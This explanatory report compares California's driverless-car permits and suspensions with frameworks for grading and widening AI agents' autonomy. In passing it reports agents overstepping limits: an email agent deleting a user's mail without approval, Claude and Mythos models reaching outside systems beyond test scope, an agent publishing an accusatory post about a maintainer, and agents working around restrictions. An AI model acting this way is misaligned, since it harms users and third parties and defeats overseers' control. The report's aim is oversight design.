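Waymo's case is the fastest in the table only because the table counts it from the US 101 incident. The DMV's order came 177 days after the first Bay Area incursions and 214 days after the first incursion in Phoenix. Cruise's case took 22 days, partly because the DMV did not have the full video for the first 11 days.

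The companies could act faster than the state because they controlled the cars. Uber stopped the day after the crash, and Waymo stopped freeway rides within four days of the Bay Area incidents. Their halts also covered other states, which one state's order can't do. But a company that stops voluntarily can decide when to restart, and Waymo's return in July proved premature.

A faster response within Waymo's fleet would have helped more than a faster response from the regulator. The 16 entries fell on four days, which suggests that when one car mishandles a closure, others with the same software often will too. Waymo might have prevented many of the later entries by keeping the rest of its fleet away from a closure after the first car's mistake. Regulators could ask companies how many minutes they need to redirect a fleet in this way, just as they now set a time limit for clearing an emergency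 area.

California's later actions were also more proportionate than Arizona's. Arizona stopped all of Uber's testing, which was hard to avoid because both the software and the safety driver had failed. California's DMV moved Cruise back one stage, to testing with a person at the wheel, and barred Waymo only from freeways. The Waymo ban covers freeways hundreds of miles from the incidents, but a smaller area would have made little sense because the cars use the same system across the state.

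A regulator can be this precise only if it understands the failure. The DMV could treat freeways separately from city streets because both kinds of evidence pointed to freeways. It had less reason to seek a narrow restriction on Cruise, because the same misjudgement could have followed a collision on any street and the department no longer trusted what the company told it.

Outsiders supplied important evidence in both California cases. Another agency told the DMV about the dragging, and police officers and a widely shared video documented the Interstate 280 incident. Relying on outsiders is risky, though, because they mostly notice what happens in public. Nobody on the street could have seen that Uber had delayed its car's braking, or that Waymo's remote assistants had a queue of requests.

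Honest reporting will remain hard to enforce, because a company that expects to lose its permit whenever it reports a serious failure may be tempted to say as little as possible. The contrast between Waymo and Cruise does give companies a reason to be open. Waymo filed a recall report on its failures and kept most of its authority, while Cruise lost its whole driverless service. But the cases also differ in severity, since the Cruise car dragged and badly injured someone, so we can't tell from them how much authority Cruise would have kept if it had described the dragging on the first day.

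Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT's AgeLab, similarly told Nusca for *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026) that companies could earn more of the public's trust by being upfront about their limitations.

### What a company must do to get its authority back

To have a restriction lifted, a company sends the California DMV data on how it has fixed the problem. If the department is satisfied, it must lift the restriction. Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (the conditions they are designed to drive in).

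The section on restrictions sets no minimum mileage, pass mark or deadline for a decision. By contrast, a company that wants to add freeways to its permit for the first time must drive 25,000 test miles and wait for a public notice. The flexible restriction process lets the DMV ask for evidence about the actual fault, which is more useful than a general mileage total. It also gives outsiders less chance to comment, and the company less certainty about what evidence will be enough.

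The number of closures would be a good place to start. By the same calculation that applies to test miles, *n* closures without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3/*n*. Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's fleet meets 50 freeway closures a day:

| Closures passed without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this would mean at 50 closures a day |
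|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | One every 2 days |
| 1,500 | 1 in 500 | One every 10 days |
| 4,500 | 1 in 1,500 | One every 30 days |

A few hundred successes would therefore be too few for a large fleet. The successes should also come from different closures, because 300 passes by the same row of cones mostly show that the cars can handle that row. Waymo can collect some of this evidence with safety drivers, as long as it counts the times the driver had to step in.

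The DMV could also set up lane closures on a test track and choose the layouts itself. A test for one known weakness should be easier to write than the general driving test the department gave up on, because the tester only has to check whether the car enters the closed lane. This would also make the department less dependent on data the company selects.

After a full suspension, a company must regain its CPUC authority as well as its DMV permit, and the rules for regaining that authority are unclear. For the pilot programs, once the DMV has reinstated the permit, the CPUC has to decide whether it is safe to resume. For deployment, the only condition in the CPUC's 2020 decision is that the authority can't be restored before the DMV permit.

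Baker's proposed decision would use one procedure for all the programmes:

1. The company sends CPUC staff proof that the DMV has reinstated its permit, and information showing that it has resolved the cause of the suspension.
2. If the remedy materially changes the approach in its Passenger Safety Plan for driverless deployment, it files an updated plan in a Tier 2 advice letter.
3. Staff reinstate the authority if the company meets the CPUC's requirements. They may refer the request to the commissioners if it raises a new policy or legal issue, or an important factual dispute.

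Zoox wanted the commissioners to decide deployment cases that involve systemic risks to passengers. San Francisco's transport agency and airport wanted staff to reinstate only pilot permits for vehicles with safety drivers, and only if the suspension had nothing to do with safety or with misleading customers or the CPUC. A group representing California's airports opposed reinstating any pilot permit suspended for alleged deception.

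Baker's procedure is quicker and avoids a second full review of how the cars drive, but it has no separate requirement for a company that misled its regulators. If Cruise had asked to return under it, staff could have accepted its assurances without a public vote, while relying on the same company to describe its own failures accurately.

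## How the autonomy of AI agents is graded and widened today

A robotaxi company in California has to apply to the DMV before it adds a city or a type of road. The person or organisation using an AI agent usually decides how much it may do alone, and can change this in the settings. Researchers have proposed autonomy levels, certificates and formal conditions for giving an agent more freedom, but so far most of these have not been put into practice.

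### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user, and several later frameworks build on this scale. Its example is a request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The model, its tools and the computer stay the same at every level, and only the division of work between user and agent changes.

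| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises articles while the user leads the research | Decide every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does some of the tasks | Edit the plan, share out the work, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, but asks for advice on what to explore | Give feedback, pause the work, request changes |
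| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision the user has reserved | Approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Writes the whole report and finds its own way round obstacles | Read the activity log, use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow task. An agent's level of autonomy therefore doesn't show how much damage it could do. An agent that can only use a calculator is fairly harmless at level 5, while one with access to a bank account could cause serious losses at level 4 if its user approves payments without reading them.

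Level 4 also depends on the agent identifying which actions are important enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with users who approve everything out of habit. They worry that an agent with goals contrary to its user's could exploit that habit to gain more freedom.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a different scale, based on whether the agent can cause consequences itself. At A0 it only observes, at A1 it recommends, and at A2 it acts after a person approves. At A3 it acts alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also delegate some of its authority to other agents. Feng and colleagues have no separate level for delegation, although delegation can make an agent's actions much harder to follow.

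Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels for vehicles to agents, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as proof that a scale can support regulation, but uses Feng and colleagues' five roles to help sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. It would apply to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. An independent body would issue it, such as a government agency, a nonprofit or a company. They suggest the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The process would work like this:

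1. The developer gives the body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which sets out evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level.
2. The body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent behaves as described, the body issues the certificate. Otherwise it asks the developer to revise the agent or the case.
4. The developer renews the certificate whenever the agent's specifications or environment change, with a quicker review for minor changes.

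The certificate would have to be renewed if the agent gained a tool that lets it alter a database, or if it moved from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

Feng and colleagues modelled the autonomy case on the safety case. An autonomy case shows that an agent involves its user as promised, but it does not show that the outcome will be safe. A developer could still use one within a safety case, for example to show that a level 3 agent will ask for advice before acting in a high-stakes situation.

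"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first tries a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it doesn't, a user gives approvals, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level.

This method partly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues want to keep separate from autonomy. An agent that never consults anyone and fails half its tasks would miss level 5 because of its poor results, even though its user has no way to steer it. An issuing body would also need to test whether the agent stops when it should, including on tasks it could finish alone. Feng and colleagues present the method as an early idea, so such a test could still be added.

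### How products set permissions

Switching an agent to a freer mode requires no certificate. The product's settings determine the agent's limits and can combine several methods. The table uses a hypothetical agent that pays a company's invoices.

| Setting | How it works | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent stops and waits for a person before it acts | A clerk confirms every payment |
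| Allowed list | The agent can take listed actions without asking | It pays regular suppliers up to $500, and a clerk confirms the rest |
| Sandbox | The agent works in a closed environment that limits what it can reach | It works on a copy of the accounts, with no connection to the bank |
| Automatic mode | The agent acts without asking | It pays every invoice that it judges to be valid |

An allowed list saves a lot of clicking, but someone has to foresee how each entry could go wrong. If a fraudster emails the agent new bank details for a regular supplier, the payment may still look like one on the list. A sandbox limits the damage even when nobody foresaw the mistake. But an agent can't pay real bills from inside a sandbox, so the company eventually has to give it access to the bank.

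Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve each action by default. Users can turn this off and let it run without approval. That resembles a move from level 2 or 3 to level 4 or 5, but it depends on the user's confidence, and no outside body has to see evidence first.

### How people use these settings

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this confidence develops. The company followed Claude Code sessions from start to finish and sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from the interface that other companies use to build on its models. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the data instead of reading it themselves.

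People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more often:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because someone who has just approved a step has little reason to interrupt it. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often, since they still leave about 91% of turns alone.

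Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical information or correct it (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The next three reasons were that users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. None of these is specifically about stopping a dangerous action, so the interruption rate mostly shows how people steer their work and is weak evidence that they would catch a harmful step in time.

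Anthropic says the change may also be due to experienced users taking on harder tasks that need more correction, and to the default setting, which pushes beginners towards approving each action.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part. It fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

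Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes from this and the data on turn length that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Success rates only partly support that conclusion, because they don't measure how much harm failures do when nobody is watching.

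Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval before acting. Anthropic notes that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

In the data from other companies' agents, about 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approvals. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, although this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

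Humans were involved in 67% of tool calls on complex work, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. This makes sense, since people don't want to approve hundreds of small steps, but it means they supervise individual actions least in the tasks where those actions are hardest to follow.

Almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can usually catch an agent's mistakes by testing the code before they release it. In law or medicine, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it, so habits from programming may not be safe there. The study covers only Anthropic's models, up to early 2026. In a later study, Anthropic looked at about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, up to April 2026, and reported that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the product.

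Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval for every action, and to focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this, because approvals make its product slower to use. The argument is still reasonable for work that people can undo. But when a payment is irreversible, intervening helps only before the money leaves the account.

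### Conditions for giving an agent more authority

Some researchers want organisations to require evidence before loosening these settings. The clearest example is *The Digital Apprentice*, a framework published in June 2026 that gives an agent a separate level for each skill. The agent starts by only observing and needs a person's explicit authorisation to reach the first working level. Each later promotion requires both evidence that the agent performs the skill well and a recorded decision by a person.

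Demotion is easier because the system automatically moves a skill back a level if the quality of the work drops. A customer service agent could lose the right to issue refunds but continue answering routine questions. This should limit the harm from a sudden decline, as long as the quality measure detects it. An agent that handles ordinary refunds well but approves a rare type of fraudulent request might keep its level for a long time.

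The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile", which turns a company's policies into a specific mandate for each agent it deploys. A bank could use one to specify what its fraud agent may do and what it must leave to staff. The company would set its own limits, so the profile would be only as strict as the company's policies.

### Singapore's framework and other public programmes

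Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses on deploying agents responsibly. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 organisations, Inside Global Tech reported.

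The framework's first step is for organisations to assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent. They should restrict its autonomy and its access to tools and data, and set checkpoints where a person must approve its next action, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI governance framework for agentic AI* (2026). The invoice agent's $500 limit would be one such checkpoint.

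Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. The framework therefore doesn't create a permit. A company in Singapore can ignore it or remove a checkpoint without asking IMDA, though it may find it harder to defend itself if something goes wrong.

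Some US states are setting up small-scale trials. Virginia is working on a pilot programme for agents, and Delaware is launching a sandbox, according to BBB National Programs' *Agentic AI Demands a New Governance Playbook*. A sandbox here usually means a supervised trial in which companies can test a new technology under special rules.

As a first step, law professor Hadfield (2026) proposes a system to register and identify agents in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, and law professor Werbach proposes a similar system, based on corporate law, in *Agents, Inc*. A register could help people harmed by an agent find out who is responsible for it. Registration alone wouldn't determine what an agent may do without approval, just as a number plate doesn't show that a car can drive itself.

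### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. It deals with the most dangerous models, and would let the government block one only in narrow circumstances. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarised the conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
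- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

To block a model under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

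California does almost the reverse with driverless cars. Its DMV can suspend a permit at once, and the company must then show why the suspension should end. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay in use until the government had persuaded a judge. A court would protect companies from arbitrary or politically motivated orders, which Hashim suggests Anthropic fears. But a judge may need weeks to understand evidence that the developer knows best, and the draft applies only when the danger is imminent.

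Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July, includes the standards for evaluators that Anthropic's draft lacks.

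Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in other ways, including its rules on companies' security and on models that escape control. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

The draft bill would have little effect on everyday decisions about agents. If an agent wrongly paid out $10 million from customers' accounts, the loss would be a hundredth of the bill's $1 billion threshold, so the government couldn't use the bill to block the model. The agent's owner would decide whether to restore the approval step.

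### Proposals that use driverless vehicles as a model

Some authors take the idea of gradual progress from driverless vehicles. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, describe four stages:

1. An assisted agent makes recommendations, and people decide.
2. A collaborative agent shares decisions and tasks with people.
3. An agent under supervised autonomy works alone in a restricted environment, and people review what it does.
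4. A fully autonomous agent works independently, while people set the policies.

An agent should advance only when there is evidence that it is safe and predictable and does what people intend. Cheng and colleagues expect agents to move through the stages faster than cars did, because software provides quicker feedback and carries less physical risk. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) also compares agents with cars, and adds that organisations should have fixed rules for when an agent must hand a case to a person.

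Cheng and colleagues base their stages on how carmakers developed driver assistance, from cruise control to automatic lane changes, and not on state permits. Waymo's cars, by contrast, already did all the driving when the California DMV first let them test without anyone at the wheel, and the state's later stages changed who could ride in them and where.

Others borrow the operational design domain (ODD). Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that nobody can assess a general AI model for every possible use. Aviation regulators don't try to certify a generic aircraft either, but approve a particular design. Khlaaf therefore proposed an ODD for AI systems that would specify:

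- the field in which people use the system, such as health or finance
- the people involved, including users, those the data describe and anyone who checks the output
- the parts of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or source code
- characteristics such as race, age and disability that could affect who is harmed
- the assets at risk, such as money or data

Under Khlaaf's proposal, a developer would assess risks separately for each intended use. In one example, the training data for a skin cancer detector include too few people with darker skin. The assessment would link the field (health), the source of the problem (training data) and the people at risk, and show that the system could miss their cancers. The proposal covers AI systems in general and is a way to find risks, not a licence to operate. It leaves open how to estimate the probability of each failure.

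*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the operational design domain (ODD) directly to agents built on language models. Here the ODD includes rules as well as physical limits: a hospital robot may be able to get through a crowded corridor, but hospital policy may forbid it at certain hours. If a corridor is dimly lit but still within the ODD, the robot can continue at a limited speed. If it leaves its ODD or has a critical failure, it enters a minimal risk condition, the driverless vehicle rules' term for a safe stop. The system then restricts the robot's plans or a person takes over. This works only if the robot can tell that it has left its ODD, and according to the paper, that check may become unreliable when conditions drift from those in the original certification.

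Interface, a European think tank, draws on British legislation in its policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025). Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the vehicle isn't criminally liable for how it drives itself, and responsibility moves to the company behind the technology. An earlier act makes sure that insurers compensate victims promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

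Interface proposes five levels of agent autonomy to help courts apply the same principle. At levels 1 and 2 the user would remain mostly liable, at levels 3 and 4 responsibility would begin to shift to the developer, and at level 5 the developer and provider would bear more of it. The brief also recommends special insurance and records of agents' decisions. These measures would give developers a reason to be careful, but they would take effect mainly after someone has been harmed.

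Legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan's proposal comes closest to a permit system. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) describes a six-part scheme drawn from the rules for driverless cars, aircraft, ships, drones and haulage companies. The parts are registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, a traceable history of the agent and a way to suspend it.

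Rajagopalan's main concern is agents with no identifiable developer or operator. Ordinary liability law fails in these cases because a victim has nobody to sue, and making the agent a legal person wouldn't help if it had no assets and no representative. The scheme would assign a responsible person to each agent, so that a court could make someone pay and the authorities could stop the agent's activity.

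## Which parts of the vehicle system could carry over to AI agents

Most of California's arrangement can be adapted to an agent that does one kind of commercial job, such as paying bills. Limits on what the agent can access are often easier to enforce than limits on a car. Evidence about its performance is harder to gather, because an agent's mistakes are less visible than a crash. Some agents can also do so many different tasks that a good record on one is weak evidence of how they will do on another.

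### The operational design domain

An agent's operational design domain (ODD) would name the tools, accounts and data it may use, whom it may deal with, how much it may spend and when. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates how independently an agent works from what it can change. An agent that can only read records may run almost unsupervised, because it can't change them.

An ODD can also cover what happens while the agent works and when it stops. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) defines an ODD for traffic software by the conditions for entering it, staying in it, and leaving it. An invoice agent might start only if the supplier's bank details match the firm's records, continue only while the day's total is below a cap, and hand unfinished payments to a clerk when it stops.

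California relies on the company to build the limits into the car, but another party's computer can enforce an AI agent's limits. A bank can refuse a $600 payment from an agent with a $500 limit, whatever the agent has concluded about the invoice, while nothing on a freeway physically stops a car from driving between cones. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl 2025) argues that software in which one computer must request an action from another can constrain agents in ways that are arguably stronger than the legal constraints on a human agent.

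An instruction to the agent is much weaker than a limit of this kind. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent OpenClaw in February 2026 to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for approval. The agent had done this properly for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much bigger, the instruction apparently dropped out of the model's working memory, and the agent started deleting emails. It could not have deleted them if the email service had given it read-only access.

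Technical limits can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet.

A limit also works only for conditions that a computer can check. The bank can compare an account number with a list, but it can't tell whether the firm ordered the goods. Similarly, a car can fail to detect a newly closed lane.

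### The safety driver

The person who approves an agent's actions or watches it work has the same job as a safety driver, but in some ways it is harder. A safety driver watches one car and can brake immediately, while a supervisor may have to follow several agents and can't recall an email once it's sent.

Stopping an agent can also be difficult. Yue couldn't stop the deletions by phone and had to run to the computer. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes other incidents in which users failed to redirect an agent, and only action from outside the conversation ended the behaviour. A stop control should therefore work without the agent's cooperation, for example by cancelling its passwords. Safahi's *Capability Is Not Permission* (2026) points out that the payments industry already works this way, because a card stops working everywhere at once when the bank cancels it.

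Agents have one advantage over cars because many of their actions can wait. A car can't stop for an hour in the middle of a junction, but an agent can hold most invoices for an hour before paying them, which gives a person time to cancel a bad payment.

None of this helps if the supervisor isn't paying attention, and Uber's safety driver in Tempe wasn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's goals. To measure attention, a firm could slip actions like those seven into its clerks' ordinary work and count how many the clerks approve. If they approve most of these actions, their approval is a poor safeguard and poor evidence that the agent works well.

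People may tolerate more questions from agents than developers expect. In the user reports that *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted, the agent did something consequential without asking in 4.2% of failures and asked needlessly in only 1.2%. These figures may exaggerate the difference, since people are more likely to report a deleted file than an unnecessary question.

### A record from the permitted area

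Completed tasks are the natural counterpart of test miles, and an agent can accumulate them quickly. While a person approves every action, the log records the agent's proposals and the person's changes, so the firm can estimate how well the agent would have done alone. The firm can also rerun last year's cases with the agent, which a robotaxi company can do only in simulation.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes how checking could decrease as an agent builds a track record. The agent first drafts actions without carrying them out, then carries out each one only after a person approves it. Later it acts alone while a person checks a sample of its actions, and finally it acts freely, with audits afterwards. Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent might assess potential customers alone but only draft contract terms. The agent can't edit the fields that record its levels.

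An agent's errors can be harder to notice than a car crash. A wrong figure in a report may go undetected for months, so a record without known errors might only mean that nobody checked. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, sets out the evidence an agent needs for each level of autonomy. It includes a standard that California does not set for its test miles: before an agent can hand over code without approval of each step, the system must have verified every claim the agent makes about its work or flagged the claim for a person to review.

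An agent's track record also reflects the setup in which it worked. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) recommends judging the model together with the software around it and the organisation's procedures. An agent that did well at a firm with careful clerks may do worse at a firm without them.

### Fresh evidence for each widening

An agent's work can expand without anyone deciding that it should, whereas everyone can see when a robotaxi company adds freeways to its service. Yue's move from a test inbox to a much larger real one was an expansion of this kind, and weeks of good behaviour in the first turned out to be poor evidence of how the agent would behave in the second. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) describes agents that keep a legitimate goal but find workarounds beyond their authority. It proposes that a system outside the agent authorise it again whenever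 the task changes materially.

"Materially" is hard to define, as the California DMV found when it drafted its safety case rules. A firm could instead list the changes that count as material, as the DMV does for changes to a vehicle's operational design domain. The list could cover higher amounts, new kinds of recipient, new tools, new data sources and the power to delegate.

The list should also include a change of model, although California's list leaves out most software updates. *Soei* proposes automatically demoting an agent if a model upgrade worsens its results on replayed tests. This is practical for software because the firm can run thousands of saved cases on the new model before switching to it.

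Evidence for expanding an AI agent's permissions should come from the new kind of work it would do, because an average over all its tasks can hide failures in that work, just as an average over all driving can hide a vehicle's failures on freeways.

Some expansions will still go unnoticed, which is a good reason for permissions to expire. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) gives each permission a named owner and an end date, while a California deployment permit has no end date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* goes further by making an agent's authority depend on continuing assurance, never on informal trust or anything the agent controls.

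### Incident reports

The most useful reports about agents would cover attempts to cross a limit, including those the software blocked. Like reports of hard braking, they can reveal a problem before it hurts anyone. A firm also needs to know how many opportunities agents had to cross a limit, as with Waymo's construction zones.

Anthropic's four incidents show how easily a company can overlook such events. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic identified in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe. Complete logs have an advantage over a stretch of road that nobody filmed, because a company can find old incidents in them if it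 searches the right ones.

Outsiders help here, as they did with Cruise. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had gone beyond the scope of a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model did this in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. It had internet access during the test and ran without its usual cyber safeguards.

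Most agents work inside one firm, out of sight of police and passers-by, so the people they affect may be the only witnesses. In one case from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the maintainer of a software project rejected a coding agent's contribution because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. California's DMV can demand information after a credible report from the public. A similar channel for agents would need some form of register so that the person complaining could find out whose agent was involved.

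### Partial restriction

Partial restriction carries over most easily. A firm can take away one tool, lower one spending limit or require approval again for one kind of action without restricting the rest of the agent's work.

After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI similarly paused only its highest-risk cyber tests, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It committed to controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring tests as they run, and reassessing how it designs them. About two months after reporting the incident, it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. Because AISI named its conditions in advance, it had a clearer way to resume than Waymo has under the freeway ban, but it also judged for itself whether it had met them.

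A restricted agent may find another way to the same result. A car barred from freeways has no way around the restriction, but an agent that has lost its payment tool might write a program that contacts the bank, or ask another agent to pay. The restriction should therefore apply to the consequence, such as money leaving the account, and not only to the tool. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which control the permissions an agent can pass to others. It also suggests revoking access automatically when an agent no longer meets the required measures of trust.

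### A second authority

California's DMV can take a car off the road even if Waymo considers it safe. Most AI agents have no equivalent check, because the firm that profits from an agent also sets its permissions.

The second authority could be a state agency or, within a firm, a finance or security department that gains nothing from the agent's speed. Outside the firm, a bank can set its own limits, and an independent body could issue the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. Safahi notes that the payments industry has long required two signatures on large transactions.

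Government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). Withdrawing a whole model affects all its users, so it resembles taking Waymo off every street. To suspend only agents' access to bank accounts, a public authority would first need to know which agents had it.

Two authorities can also leave a risk that neither covers, as the DMV and the CPUC did with San Diego's trolley tracks. With an invoice agent, the bank might assume that the firm checks whether each invoice is genuine, while the firm assumes that the bank screens for fraud. Each risk therefore has to be assigned to a named party.

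### Illustration: an agent that pays invoices

In this example, whose figures are all invented, a firm receives 900 invoices a month from suppliers it knows, 600 for $500 or less and 300 for between $500 and $5,000. The firm wants an agent to pay them, and later to pay some new suppliers too.

| Stage | Boundary | Evidence before it starts | Trigger for restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A clerk approves each payment | The agent can only draft payments, and the bank releases those a clerk approves | Good results on a copy of last year's accounts | Any attempt to release a payment itself: back to the copy |
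| 2. The agent pays known suppliers alone, up to $500 | The bank pays only accounts on a list the agent can't edit, up to $10,000 a day | 3,000 correct drafts of this kind; 300 planted false invoices, all sent to a clerk | One payment of a false invoice, or two wrong amounts in a month: back to stage 1 |
| 3. The agent pays known suppliers up to $5,000, and new ones up to $500 | A clerk adds each new supplier to the list; the bank holds new suppliers' payments and all those above $500 for 24 hours; the cap is $40,000 a day | 3,000 correct drafts of larger payments and 300 to new suppliers; 300 more planted invoices of each kind | One wrong payment to a new supplier or above $500: that kind needs approval again, and the rest continues |

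The finance director, rather than the team that uses the agent, decides whether it moves up a stage, because the team would benefit from a quick decision. Restrictions take effect immediately, without a decision from the director.

The firm can collect 3,000 small drafts in five months. By the same calculation that applies to test miles, 3,000 correct drafts rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above about 1 in 1,000. If every error lost the full amount, the highest plausible loss per payment would be:

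- Stage 2: $500 × 1/1,000 = $0.50
- Stage 3, for larger payments: $5,000 × 1/1,000 = $5

The highest plausible loss on 600 small payments is about $300 a month, which the firm can compare with the cost of a clerk's time. For larger payments, the highest plausible loss is ten times as high, at $5 per payment, although the agent has passed the same test. Reducing it to 50 cents by evidence alone would require 30,000 correct drafts, which would take more than eight years at 300 a month. The 24-hour hold is a better solution, because the loss also falls to 50 cents if the clerk catches nine in ten wrong payments during the hold.

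This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that the future resembles the past. A software fault could break the first assumption by causing hundreds of wrong payments in a day, which is why there is a daily cap. Fraudsters could break the second by learning about the $500 limit and sending invoices for $499. Unlike roads, fraudsters adapt to the system they face, so the firm has to keep changing its planted invoices.

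When the firm replaces the model, the agent reruns the saved invoices, including the false ones. It then returns to stage 1 for 300 small drafts, which takes about two weeks. Larger payments and those to new suppliers need approval until the firm has enough new drafts of each kind.

### Unclear boundaries

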